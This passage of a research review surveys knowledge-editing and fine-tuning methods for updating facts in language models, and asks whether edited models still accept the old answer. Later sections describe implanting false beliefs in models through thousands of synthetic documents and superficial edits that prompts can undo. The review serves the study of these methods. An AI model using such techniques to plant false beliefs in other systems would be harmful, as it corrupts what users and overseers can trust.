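The scoring understates the acceptance rates, because the researchers excluded every statement that a model called true both before and after the edit but kept those that it called true before and false afterwards. Still, the gap is large, and it runs in the opposite direction from the result of Davidson and colleagues, whose fine-tuned models produced the new answer and also accepted it. A weight edit can make a model produce a name without making it call that name correct, much as Hase and colleagues found with their small model.

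The researchers didn't ask the edited models about the old answer, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", so their results can't show whether the models were multi-verse. A model that rejects the new answer might still accept the old one, or it might reject both.

The closest published test of whether the old answer remains after an edit seems to be HalluEditBench, which Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* They collected more than 6,000 questions that models answered wrongly, so that every edit had a real error to correct. For example, one model named Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist after Jakub Pachocki had replaced him. They also removed facts with several answers in Wikidata, so the new answer is more likely to rule out the old one. After editing, they asked yes-or-no questions, some with "No"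 as the correct answer.

However, their description of the benchmark doesn't require those questions to propose the model's old answer. A question about some other wrong name would show whether the model says yes to everything, but not whether it still accepts Sutskever. The researchers plot the scores without listing them, but they report that only putting the new fact in the prompt clearly improved the average over yes-or-no, multiple-choice, reworded and reversed questions. GRACE, which leaves the original weights alone and stores edits in a separate memory, was the best method on the original question but made the model worse on every other type.

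More recent evaluations still leave this gap. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to write three rewordings of each edited question and three questions about neighbouring facts, but none that propose the old answer. The judging prompt in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* instructs the judge to fail a response that gives several answers without settling on one, but to ignore other discussion as long as the final answer is clear and matches the new fact. A model could therefore pass without ever saying whether the old fact is true.

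#### Editing with "not"

Liu and colleagues also tested whether edited models handle negation. After the Darrieux edit, a model should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". On CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer after "is not" in 69.4% of cases with MEMIT and 73.1% with AlphaEdit. On Wiki-Counterfact it did so in only 4 to 8% of cases, so the results are less uniform than the researchers' conclusion that all nine methods collapsed on all four datasets. The researchers don't report how often unedited models make the same mistake with facts they already know, so some of the errors could come from a general weakness with "not".

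The failure is unsurprising because a left-to-right model reads "Danielle Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not". The key is therefore the same in both prompts, and the layer returns the same edited value. The two prompts can be distinguished only in later processing.

When Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama 3 with sentences of the form "X is not English" and then asked for X, the edited models still gave the negated answer in 81.5% of CounterFact cases. A developer who tried to mark an old answer as wrong by editing in "The cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is not Hoibalbali" would make "Hoibalbali" the target of the edit, and might well strengthen that answer. This is a prediction, because Liu and colleagues used new answers in their negated edits, not old ones.

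### Facts that depend on the edited one

Two 2023 benchmarks, MQuAKE (Zhong et al.) and RippleEdits, test whether editing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. They are more demanding than tests that only reword the question, but they don't check whether the model rejects the old answer.

#### Too much of the new answer

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, looked more closely at what edited models answer instead. In their example, an edit changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. When asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the model should now name Jobs's college. It could also name Gates's college, the original answer, or reply "Steve Jobs", which is not a college. Their benchmark, EVOKE, measures the probability of each answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct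 Generalization* (2026) also uses it.

One remedy tested on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, is LTI (Learn the Inference). It constrains the edited model's internal processing to resemble that of an unedited model with the new fact in its prompt.

| Model | Original answer | Correct new answer | The edited name itself | Correct answer beats original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 12.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 30.7% |
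| ROME | 3.7% | 18.0% | 41.0% | 80.9% |
| ROME with LTI | 6.4% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 77.4% |
| MEMIT | 5.8% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 75.7% |
| MEMIT with LTI | 7.2% | 17.0% | 16.4% | 70.3% |

The original answer was still at least as likely as the correct one for about 19% of the questions after a ROME edit and about 24% after a MEMIT edit. On average, the edited name was the most likely of the three answers.

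LTI greatly reduced that error, but it also made the old answer more likely again. The same happened with both methods on GPT-2 XL. So some of the apparent suppression of the old answer came from overfitting, which had raised the probability of the edited name and lowered that of every other answer, including the old one. Limiting this effect restored part of the old answer's probability.

Overfitting is also stronger on questions that share the edit's subject than on those that share its relation. When Zhang and colleagues asked an edited GPT-J a different question about the same subject, such as when Microsoft was founded, ROME raised the average probability of the edited name from 0.6% to 54.2%. For a different subject with the same relation, such as the founder of Amazon, the probability rose only from 0.3% to 2.5%. This is expected of a method that uses the subject as the key.

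#### One edit against another

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a second edit removes the first. In their simplest test, they edit a model to give a new answer to a question, then edit it again to give a different one. They report how often the second edit's answer becomes more likely than the first edit's, and how far the probability of the first edit's answer falls after the second edit.

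With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the newest answer was more likely than the previous one in 99.8% of cases, and the previous answer lost 96.9% of its probability. With MEMIT, the newest answer was more likely in 83.9% of cases, but the previous answer lost only 32.3% of its probability. Measuring only which answer is more likely would miss most of the difference between the two methods.

In a harder test, the second edit contradicts the first by changing the reverse relation. The first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice, so Marie's husband should no longer be Jacques. The table shows how much probability the outdated fact lost in GPT-J. Its last two columns come from a test in which a third fact connects the two edits and should stay the same. For example, one edit changes the language of *Hamlet* to French, another changes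 Shakespeare's language to German, and the model should still name Shakespeare as the author of *Hamlet*.

| Method | Outdated fact, reverse edit | Outdated fact, connected edit | Connecting fact that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 97.2% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| MEND | 60.7% | 64.0% | 43.0% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 39.3% | 81.0% |
| MEMIT | −1.2% | 28.8% | 64.5% |

In the reverse test, ROME and MEMIT left the outdated fact unchanged. This was expected from the update formula, because the outdated fact's key was "Marie" and the second edit's key was "Jacques". A verification question that leads the model to start from the old drug's name might reveal the same failure.

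Fine-tuning appears to do far better, and Li and colleagues suggest that it detects the reversed update more effectively, but it also removed 90% of the probability of the connecting fact, about as much as it removed from the outdated one. General damage to everything near the edit would explain both drops without any inference by the model. The expected answers in this test are also debatable, because an author can write in German without having written every play in German.

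A further experiment suggests that these methods can make other answers less likely whether they contradict the new answer or are compatible with it. Li and colleagues took relations with several correct answers, such as the awards that the journalist Uri Avnery received. They changed one correct answer to a wrong one and then changed it back. With ROME on GPT-J, 67% of the other correct answers ended up less likely than before when the restored answer was close to them in meaning, and 79% when it wasn't. With single-layer fine-tuning, the share was more than 96% in both cases. A fall in the old answer's probability therefore doesn't prove that the model treats it as false.

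Training MEMIT on three correct answers at once cut the share to between 2% and 4%. That helps with relations such as awards, where several answers can be correct. For a relation that allows only one answer, a developer needs a method that deliberately lowers the probability of the old answer.

### What happens when an edit fades

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it, for a new task or a new style of reply. If an edit only hides the old answer, this later training might bring it back. In the two studies that tested this, edits often faded, but the original answer usually didn't return.

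Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, then fine-tuned them on common-sense or multi-step questions, in 254 configurations. Fine-tuning damaged some edits much more than others. With 100 ZsRE edits on Llama 2, LoRA training lowered edit success by 9.7 percentage points for MEMIT and 35.4 for AlphaEdit. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable because the method protects other facts by storing edits in directions those facts barely use. Changing those directions hardly affects the loss on other data, so later training can freely overwrite the edits.

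Of their two datasets, ZsRE requires the model to produce the new answer, while CounterFact only requires it to rank the new answer above the old one. After 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, LoRA training lowered success by 30.1 points on ZsRE but by only 4.8 on CounterFact. Although the datasets contain different facts, the contrast suggests that when an edit fades, the model mostly replaces the new answer with something other than the old one.

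Llama 2 may be an exception. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, LoRA training lowered the edits' success rate from 99.1% to 52.4%, which would mean that the old answer was at least as likely as the new one in nearly half the cases. But the paper's figures for this model are inconsistent. For 1,000 edits followed by training of all layers, one table lists a score of 90.55% for Llama 2, while another lists the same number under GPT-2 XL.

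After fine-tuning, an edited model sometimes returns to the original fact and sometimes gives a third answer. One edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Another changed the origin of a television series from India to Poland, and the fine-tuned model answered India again. Cheng and colleagues don't count how often the original answer returns, but they report that models often switch to a more common word of the same kind.

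Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited 50 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted with some confidence, then trained the edited models on web text or other tasks. In one example, they used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, then trained the model on web text. Facts from pretraining survived the further training much better than most edits did.

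| Stage | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | Microsoft 26%, Nokia 20% |
| After the edit | Apple 99%, Nokia 0.4% |
| After 0.4 epochs of training | Apple 30%, Intel 18% |
| After 0.8 epochs | Intel 18%, Apple 13% |
| After 2 epochs | Intel 25%, Nokia 15% |

The probability of "Microsoft" fell below 0.1% after the edit, and the word never returned to the top three answers. Across the 50 facts, the models likewise tended to give related terms, and the original answer remained unlikely. Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing the previous knowledge. A plausible reason is that ROME's closed-form update replaces the value stored under the subject's key, and later training disturbs the new value but does nothing to restore the old one.

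That conclusion covers only the edited prompt, because neither study asked edited models to judge the old answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* also cites work by Xie and colleagues in which carefully written prompts made edited models return to their original knowledge. A model's failure to produce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is gone. Wen and Zhang had removed any training text that shared content words with the prompts or the original answers. Ordinary training data would mention Microsoft and its products, so training on it could teach the model the old answer again.

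## Tests of training methods that act against the old answer

The objectives used in paraphrase training and in weight edits such as ROME and MEMIT don't include the old answer. Developers can train against the old answer by changing the loss to penalise it or changing the training text to conflict with it. Some of these methods clearly make models produce the old answer less often, but it is much less clear whether they also make models reject it, because most tests used only recall questions.

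### Subtracting the old facts

F-Learning, short for "forgetting before learning", tries to remove the old answer before teaching the new one. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgetting before Learning*, start by fine-tuning the model on the old facts, which it has already learned. They treat the resulting change in the weights as an estimate of what the old facts contribute. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the original weights and fine-tune the result on the new facts:

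$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta, \text{old}) - \theta\big), \qquad \theta^* = \mathrm{FT}(\theta', \text{new})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights, FT for fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ for the strength of the forgetting step. If training on the old facts moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.520 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the forgetting step sets the weight to 0.490.

In principle, subtracting the weight change could affect verification questions as well as recall. Davidson and colleagues found that training on statements of a fact also taught models to confirm it. A small change to the weights and the opposite change have roughly opposite effects at every prompt. So if training on statements about Hoibalbali makes a model more likely to answer "yes" when a user asks whether Hoibalbali is the cure, subtracting that change should make "yes" less likely. But this holds only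 for small changes, and further training on a fact the model already knows well may affect different weights from those that first stored it. Ni and colleagues tested only recall, so they did not check this prediction.

The researchers first trained the models on the old facts for three epochs so that there would be something to remove. On reworded ZsRE questions, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters then scored 74.7% after ordinary full fine-tuning and 81.5% with F-Learning. On CounterFact, the scores were 44.1% and 45.6%. The CounterFact score rose to 51.7% when the researchers used LoRA to estimate the change to subtract and full fine-tuning to teach the new facts. On another model, BLOOM, the gain on ZsRE was only 0.3 points.

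The absolute scores on ZsRE are hard to interpret. The Llama 2 model that had learned only the old answers already scored 43.2% when tested for the new answers on these rewordings. The scoring presumably gives partial credit, perhaps for tokens that the two answers share. The researchers do not report how often the updated models still gave the old answer.

F-Learning requires the developer to know every old answer, since the first step trains on them. Ni and colleagues also warn that subtracting the weight changes from full fine-tuning sometimes destroyed the model's core functions, which is why they tried LoRA for that step. They measured side effects by the share of unrelated predictions that stayed the same. F-Learning did no worse than ordinary full fine-tuning on this measure, but both did badly on CounterFact, at about 28%. A later comparison by Nguyen and colleagues found clearer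 damage. After CounterFact updates to a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters, the MMLU score fell from 71.7% to 58.3% with F-Learning, but only to 70.5% with ordinary LoRA.

### Widening the gap between the two answers

CoRSA, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, trains against the old answer at the same time as it teaches the new one. They measure how strongly a model prefers the new answer to a question $x$ by the margin

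$$m = \log P(\text{new} \mid x) - \log P(\text{old} \mid x)$$

The margin is negative before the update and should be positive afterwards. A model that gives the new answer a probability of 0.31 and the old one 0.30 has a margin of 0.03. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, the margin is 4.6.

Ordinary fine-tuning increases the margin mainly by raising the new answer's log-probability. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the log-probabilities of both answers while training the Qwen 3 model on MQuAKE, and found that ordinary fine-tuning taught the new answer but left the old one fairly probable. They suggest that the two answers are often similar in meaning, so learning the new one can partly restore the old one's probability. Ren and Sutherland measured this kind of spillover between similar replies. The plot uses a logarithmic scale, so the old answer's probability may still be small in absolute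 terms. It can be at most 0.05 once the new answer reaches 0.95. But that could still be enough for the model to give the old answer when a user words the question differently.

CoRSA therefore adds a DPO loss to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with equal weight. If $m_0$ is the margin before the update, the DPO part is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - m_0)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is 0.1. This loss is 0.69 at the start and falls to 0.31 once the margin has grown by 10. The model can reduce it by making the new answer more likely or the old one less likely.

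#### Why a flatter loss should make the update last

Suppose a developer later trains the same LoRA weights on other facts and changes them by $\Delta$. Nguyen and colleagues show that the new answer is sure to stay ahead if

$$m > -\langle \nabla m, \Delta \rangle + \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

The first term on the right is how much the later training directly lowers the margin. The developer cannot control this in advance, because nobody knows which facts will change next. In the second term, $\kappa$ is an upper bound on how sharply the margin curves as the weights move. Suppose the first term is zero and the weights move by a distance of 1. If $\kappa$ is 2, the margin can fall by at most 1, so a margin of 4.6 is safe. If $\kappa$ is 10, the margin could fall by as much as 5, and the old answer might return.

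CoRSA reduces the curvature with sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, it estimates which nearby weights would give the highest loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the actual weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. When the gradients of the fine-tuning and DPO losses conflict, CoRSA also removes the part of each that opposes the other. The theoretical support is somewhat indirect, because the method flattens the training loss and not the margin. Each step needs two passes through the model, so training takes about 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as with ordinary LoRA.

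#### How often the old answer survives

The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. The first two columns give results on reworded questions from CounterFact. For the last column, the researchers trained the updated model further on MQuAKE and counted how often an old answer that had seemed overwritten came back.

| Method | Gives old answer | Gives new answer | MMLU (71.7% before) | Old answer returns later |
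|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.81% | 25.29% | 70.5% | 17.09% |
| MEMIT | 8.58% | 26.95% | 55.1% | 12.68% |
| F-Learning | 7.07% | 28.71% | 58.3% | 10.53% |
| CoRSA | 1.28% | 39.71% | 70.8% | 7.72% |

CoRSA reduced the old answer's share the most and did almost no harm to general knowledge as measured by MMLU. It also kept that share lower than LoRA did on the other two datasets, at 2.21% on ZsRE and 0.03% on MQuAKE.

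But the old answer accounts for only a small part of the failures on CounterFact. The model gave neither the old nor the new answer to at least 65% of the reworded questions after LoRA and at least 59% after CoRSA. CoRSA reduced the old answer's share by 8.5 points and raised the new answer's by 14.4. So even if every old answer that disappeared had become a new one, that would explain only 8.5 of the 14.4 points.

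The last column suggests that some old answers were only suppressed. After CoRSA the model rarely gave them, yet 7.72% returned when it learned unrelated facts. With Llama 3.1, 3.71% returned after CoRSA, about a third of the figure for LoRA. When the weight edits that Wen and Zhang studied faded, the model usually gave a third answer, neither the old one nor the new one. But Wen and Zhang used a much older model and had filtered the original answers out of the later training text.

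It is also unclear which part of CoRSA suppresses the old answer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components one at a time, they reported only the share of new answers and the MMLU score. On CounterFact, the share of new answers fell from 39.7% to 29.0% without DPO, which penalizes the old answer, and to 27.4% without the flattening method. Both matter about equally for learning the new answer, so the penalty doesn't explain the whole improvement.

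CoRSA needs a list of old answers, and every test required the model to produce an answer rather than judge one. The DPO loss lowers the probability of "Jeff Bezos" when a user asks who runs Amazon. It does not train the model's response to "Does Jeff Bezos run Amazon?", so the model could still say yes. A developer could apply the same loss to yes-or-no questions about the old answer by preferring "no" to "yes", but CoRSA does not include this.

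### Choosing which answer to reject

DPO needs a rejected response for every question, and researchers have chosen it in different ways.

In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) took the rejected responses from the model itself. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 128 Japanese news articles published after its training data ended. In each round, the model learned from 200 paraphrases of every article, then from 50 questions and answers about it. They then asked the model the same questions and used its replies as the rejected responses and the correct answers as the preferred ones.

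Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) present a method called SYNAPSE in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. SYNAPSE first trains a model on generated news articles of about 1,000 words about invented events in the 2030s. It then uses DPO to favour a correct answer with its reasoning over three kinds of bad response: the outdated answer, an invented answer and an unnecessary refusal. A stronger model writes both the preferred and the rejected responses.

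| Method | Preferred response | Rejected response | Must the developer know the old answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRSA | The new answer | The old answer | Yes |
| PASTA | The correct answer from the article | The model's own answer after fine-tuning | No |
| SYNAPSE | Reasoning followed by the new answer | The outdated answer, an invented answer or a refusal | Yes, if the fact had an earlier answer |

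In theory, PASTA should limit the squeezing effect described earlier, because its rejected response is the one the model currently ranks highest, so the training acts on an answer the model would give.

The same choice makes PASTA a poor fit for the multi-verse state, where the model has already stopped producing the old answer. If a fine-tuned model already answers "Drelmavine", PASTA will use "Drelmavine" as the rejected response, and the old answer, "Hoibalbali", will never appear. When the rejected and preferred responses are identical, their gradients cancel and the model learns nothing from the pair. When the rejected response is a correct answer in different words, DPO trains against a correct answer. Such pairs would have been fairly common, since the model answered 38% of the sampled questions correctly before DPO in the first round, and the published algorithm keeps every pair.

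Asking the model each question *before* any training would probably work better. It would usually give the old answer, so the developer would not need to know that answer in advance.

PASTA helped models learn new facts. Accuracy on newly written questions rose from 2% to a maximum of 68% over seven rounds, compared with a maximum of 46% in a version without DPO. When PASTA used ten times as many questions and answers, accuracy reached 82%. Each figure comes from a sample of 100 questions, so small differences mean little. Most of the news was about new events, such as which songs led a chart in a particular week of 2024, so there was often no old answer to displace. In the researchers' example, DPO removed an invented claim that a song had led the chart for six weeks. The researchers did not count outdated answers or ask verification questions.

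The score on a Japanese test of general conversation fell about 14% over the seven rounds, from 4.42 to 3.81, though Yamamoto and Kawahara call the loss minimal.

#### When rejection spreads too far

Most of the invented events used to test SYNAPSE don't replace a known fact either. After learning 542 facts about invented events, Llama 3.1 answered 73.7% of questions correctly, but this is little evidence of whether old answers were displaced. In a smaller but more relevant experiment on MQuAKE, Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on 100 counterfactual changes, with the false new answer preferred and the original true answer rejected. They then tried adding questions about unchanged facts, with the true answer preferred and an invented one rejected.

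| Preference data | Changed facts | New questions affected by the changes | Unchanged facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.2% | 2.0% | 54.1% |
| Changed facts only | 73.1% | 76.0% | 10.0% |
| Unchanged facts only | 0.9% | 3.0% | 58.7% |
| Both | 85.0% | 77.0% | 52.1% |

Training only on changed facts cut accuracy on unchanged facts about the same or similar entities from 54.1% to 10.0%. In every training pair, the original answer was the rejected one, so the model could lower the loss by learning to avoid whatever it had learned before. Adding unchanged facts to the training data ruled out that shortcut, restored most of the lost accuracy, and even improved results on the changed facts.

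Explicit invalidation could fail in the same way on verification questions. A model trained to answer "no" about a hundred former office-holders might start answering "no" about current ones too. To prevent this, a developer would need to include questions about unchanged facts, where the correct answer is "yes", in the training data.

The training also did some damage outside the edited facts. After Llama 3.1 learned the 542 events, its score on a harder version of MMLU fell from 44.5% to 40.4%. Mixing in general preference data brought it back to 43.8%. All these tests required the model to produce an answer.

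### Training on generated contradictions

A developer can leave the loss unchanged and instead add text that marks false statements as false. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) have the model write this text. Given a seed statement, the model generates statements that follow from it and others that contradict it, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then finds the most probable set of true-or-false labels that contains no contradiction, and fine-tunes the model on the labeled statements.

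Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Emperor Meiji was the first emperor of modern Japan" and 0.6 to "Emperor Meiji was the last Japanese emperor". Each statement is more likely true than false on its own, and accepting both would score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The method rules this out because the statements contradict each other. The best remaining choice is to accept the first and reject the second, which scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

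For tasks that involve judging claims, the researchers explicitly invalidate each rejected statement by training the model to answer "False" when asked to verify it.

They tested the approach with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and other entities. With a prompt containing four examples, the model judged 71.7% of the claims correctly. Training on seed statements that it had written and labelled itself raised this to 80.0%, and adding implications and contradictions raised it to 83.5%. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the second gain is uncertain. When the researchers left out the consistency check, the score fell to 77.5%, which suggests that badly labelled contradictions can reduce accuracy.

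These results show that a model can learn better verdicts from statements it has labelled itself. The experiment did not replace any facts, so it doesn't show whether the model would reject an old answer it had learned. The researchers also did not test contradictions separately from implications.

To update a model, Akyürek and colleagues use a different method, in which they take the new fact as true and train only on that fact and its implications. They leave out the contradictions, which are most likely to affect how the old answer is judged. On the reversal data of Berglund and colleagues, the method improved answers to reversed questions without much harm to answers to the original ones, but Akyürek and colleagues report that it did not completely solve the problem.

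Putting the contradictions back would be easy, and the developer might not need to know the old answer, because the model that writes them hasn't yet learned the new fact and so still has the old answer in its weights. If the model were asked to contradict "Rishi Sunak is the UK's head of government", it might well write "Boris Johnson is the UK's head of government", which the method could then label as false. But it might also write only that Sunak is not the head of government, and training on that sentence as a false claim would not train the model against answering "Johnson".

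### Surrounding the new fact with supporting documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning uses far more text about each fact. A developer describes a world in which the new fact is true, including the fact's background and consequences. A language model then turns the description into thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents, and the developer trains the target model on them.

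In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) 24 false facts, each in a separate copy of the model. They trained each copy with LoRA on 40,000 generated documents (about 20 million tokens) and 40,000 ordinary web pages. By comparison, Davidson and colleagues used ten sentences per fact.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model treats an implanted fact like something it learned in pretraining. They call this "belief depth" and measure it in three ways:

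- *Generality* is how far the model uses the fact in related tasks. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, it might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- *Robustness* is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure, such as an instruction to answer from first principles or a debate with another model.
- *Internal representation* is whether statements of the fact look like true statements in the model's internal states.

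The results depended heavily on how strongly the new fact conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Easy to implant, with no earlier answer to displace |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held up under pressure |
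| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held up under pressure |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged |

For most of the facts, telling the model that its recent training had included something false lowered the rate of implanted answers only slightly. Letting a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model reason for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently bring back the original answer either. In one case, the reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but the final answer was still 450°F.

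The gravity fact produced a different result. The trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text containing that law and asked what was false, it correctly identified the law as false. This inconsistency differs from the multi-verse state, but a test of recall alone would miss it too.

Some of the other tests could also miss a multi-verse state. For open questions, a judge model decided whether each reply was closer to the original fact or the implanted one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous replies. The multiple-choice questions offered both answers and made the model pick one, so a model that would confirm both 350°F and 450°F in separate questions could still consistently choose 450°F. The internal measurements give some evidence that the change went further. For most kinds of fact, a classifier trained to distinguish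 true from false statements labelled the implanted fact true and the original false.

#### What makes the documents work

Slocum and colleagues also varied the training text. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of the original description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions, but much worse on tests of indirect consequences. A developer who checked only direct questions would see little benefit from variety.

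Models usually started to adopt the new fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and obvious falsehoods needed more. It made little difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. This explained roughly 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

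The researchers compared documents on how consistent, direct, realistic and credible they were, but not on whether they denied the original fact. So the stronger results could come from the amount of text, its variety, the detailed supporting story, or statements that the original answer is wrong. A developer can use the method without knowing the old answer, but the generated documents are then less likely to say that it is wrong.

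#### A closer test of rejection

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a test closer to a verification question about the old answer. Their questions took the original fact for granted, so a model that had adopted the new fact had to contradict the question. They tested 25 copies of Qwen 3 (8 billion parameters), each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact. In every category of fact, the trained copies did better than the original model with the false fact in its prompt. This suggests that training on enough text can, at least sometimes, make a model act against an old answer. As in the earlier study, the researchers did not separate documents that denied the original fact from those that only supported the new one.

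Their main proposal avoids training a new model for each fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts and stated each fact in a marked part of the prompt before its documents. This was meant to teach the model to treat any fact in that position as true, even one not seen in training. On simple questions about unseen facts, the model acted on the supplied fact without citing the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In one response, it dismissed the true fact as outdated.

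This is some evidence that a model can learn a general habit of replacing old answers. Hase and colleagues doubted that existing training provides such a habit. However, the habit was fairly fragile. When a user questioned the answer twice and claimed that authoritative sources disagreed, the model abandoned the new answer more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. The habit also depends on the new fact being in the prompt, so the old answer presumably returns when the fact is left out.

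Synthetic documents can have side effects that general exams miss. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on the documents alone sometimes brought up the implanted fact in conversations only distantly related to it. Adding ordinary web text to the training data reduced this, and starting each synthetic document with a marker that was left out of the loss reduced it further. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on one false fact became worse at telling real entities from invented ones, and so possibly too willing to accept fictional things as real, although their scores on MMLU and two other exams barely changed.

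### When the training text never names the old answer

None of these studies isolates the effect of explicit invalidation on a replaced fact. The versions of CoRSA and PASTA without DPO come closest, but the researchers scored them on how often they gave the correct new answer, not on whether they rejected the old one. The deductive closure training experiments test verdicts directly but don't replace a fact. Training on synthetic documents does replace facts, but it changes many things at once. The three-group experiment described earlier would be the clearest test.

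Even if explicit invalidation works, it is rare in ordinary text. Davidson and colleagues point out that real-world updates mostly add information without marking what they replace as wrong. Early reports of a new prime minister may name the old one, but later articles about a summit or a budget often name only the current one, and a revised web page shows only the new price or address.

Yu and Ji (2024), in *Information Association for Language Model Updating by Mitigating LM-Logical Discrepancy*, used 50 news articles from March and April 2023. One of their training examples is a question about how the football club Bayern Munich has changed since Thomas Tuchel became manager. The answer names Tuchel but not the manager he replaced, so a model could learn it without any signal that the previous manager had left.

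Yu and Ji trace the wider problem to the difference between how likely a sentence is to appear in text and how likely it is to be true. If Tom is from New York, he is certainly from the US. But "Tom is from the US" is unlikely to come after "Tom is from New York" in text, because it adds nothing. Training on the first sentence makes that text more likely, but doesn't necessarily make the model use what the sentence implies, such as that a rival answer is false.

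Their remedy is to train the model to write out the relevant article before it answers. This raised the factual consistency of its answers by up to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with other ways of fine-tuning. Performance on older tasks fell slightly, but including a small sample of the earlier training data limited the loss. The tests covered only the model's answers to questions about the news, not whether it rejected outdated answers. But if a model wrote out an article naming the new manager before judging an answer that named the old one, it could compare the two in context, and the developer would not need to know the old answer.

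Most of the other methods need a way to find the old answer. For a well-known fact, a developer could ask the model before the update, as suggested for PASTA, or look up an earlier version of a database. Asking the model would miss old answers that it can recognise but not produce. Lin and colleagues found that such answers were common when training text put the name first.

The developer also has to decide whether the relation allows only one true answer at a time. A program that treats every different answer as outdated would usually be right about heads of government, but it would often train the model against true statements about people's occupations, since a person can have several. So a system that generates its own invalidations would need to determine which answers can be true together before it trains against any of them.

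## Measurements of what remains of the old answer inside the model

When a fine-tuned model stops giving an old answer, training may have removed that answer from the weights, or the answer may still be there but rank below the new one. The worked softmax example showed that a model can stop giving the old answer even when it still ranks second. In a multi-verse model, something of the old answer clearly remains if the model accepts that answer in particular and not just any plausible name. Measurements inside models can help show where that trace is and whether the old answer can be recovered. Most of these measurements concern weight edits or new facts about other subjects, so they provide only indirect evidence about paraphrase training.

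### What would count as evidence

Researchers look for a lost fact in three main ways.

| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability: how likely the model finds a statement of the fact | Training on the fact still affects the model's predictions | Whether the effect is specific to this fact, and whether the model can use it |
| Probe: a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text | The activations contain that information | Whether the model uses it |
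| Intervention: a change to activations or weights, followed by a test of the output | The changed part affects the answer | Whether that part stores the fact or only passes it on |

Interventions can give the best evidence that a model still stores the old fact, but only if the researcher could not have supplied the answer. Suppose a model now names Drelmavine as the cure, but names Hoibalbali again after a researcher changes its weights. If the researcher made the same kind of change for every fact and used no information about this one, the name must have come from what was left in the model. If the prompt contained "Hoibalbali", or the researcher tried many changes until one produced it, the evidence is much weaker. Failing to find the old fact with any of these methods is weak evidence that it is gone, because it may be stored in a form or place that nobody tested.

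### Mentioning the old answer can bring it back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain prompt but the old one when certain text precedes the prompt. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but names Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

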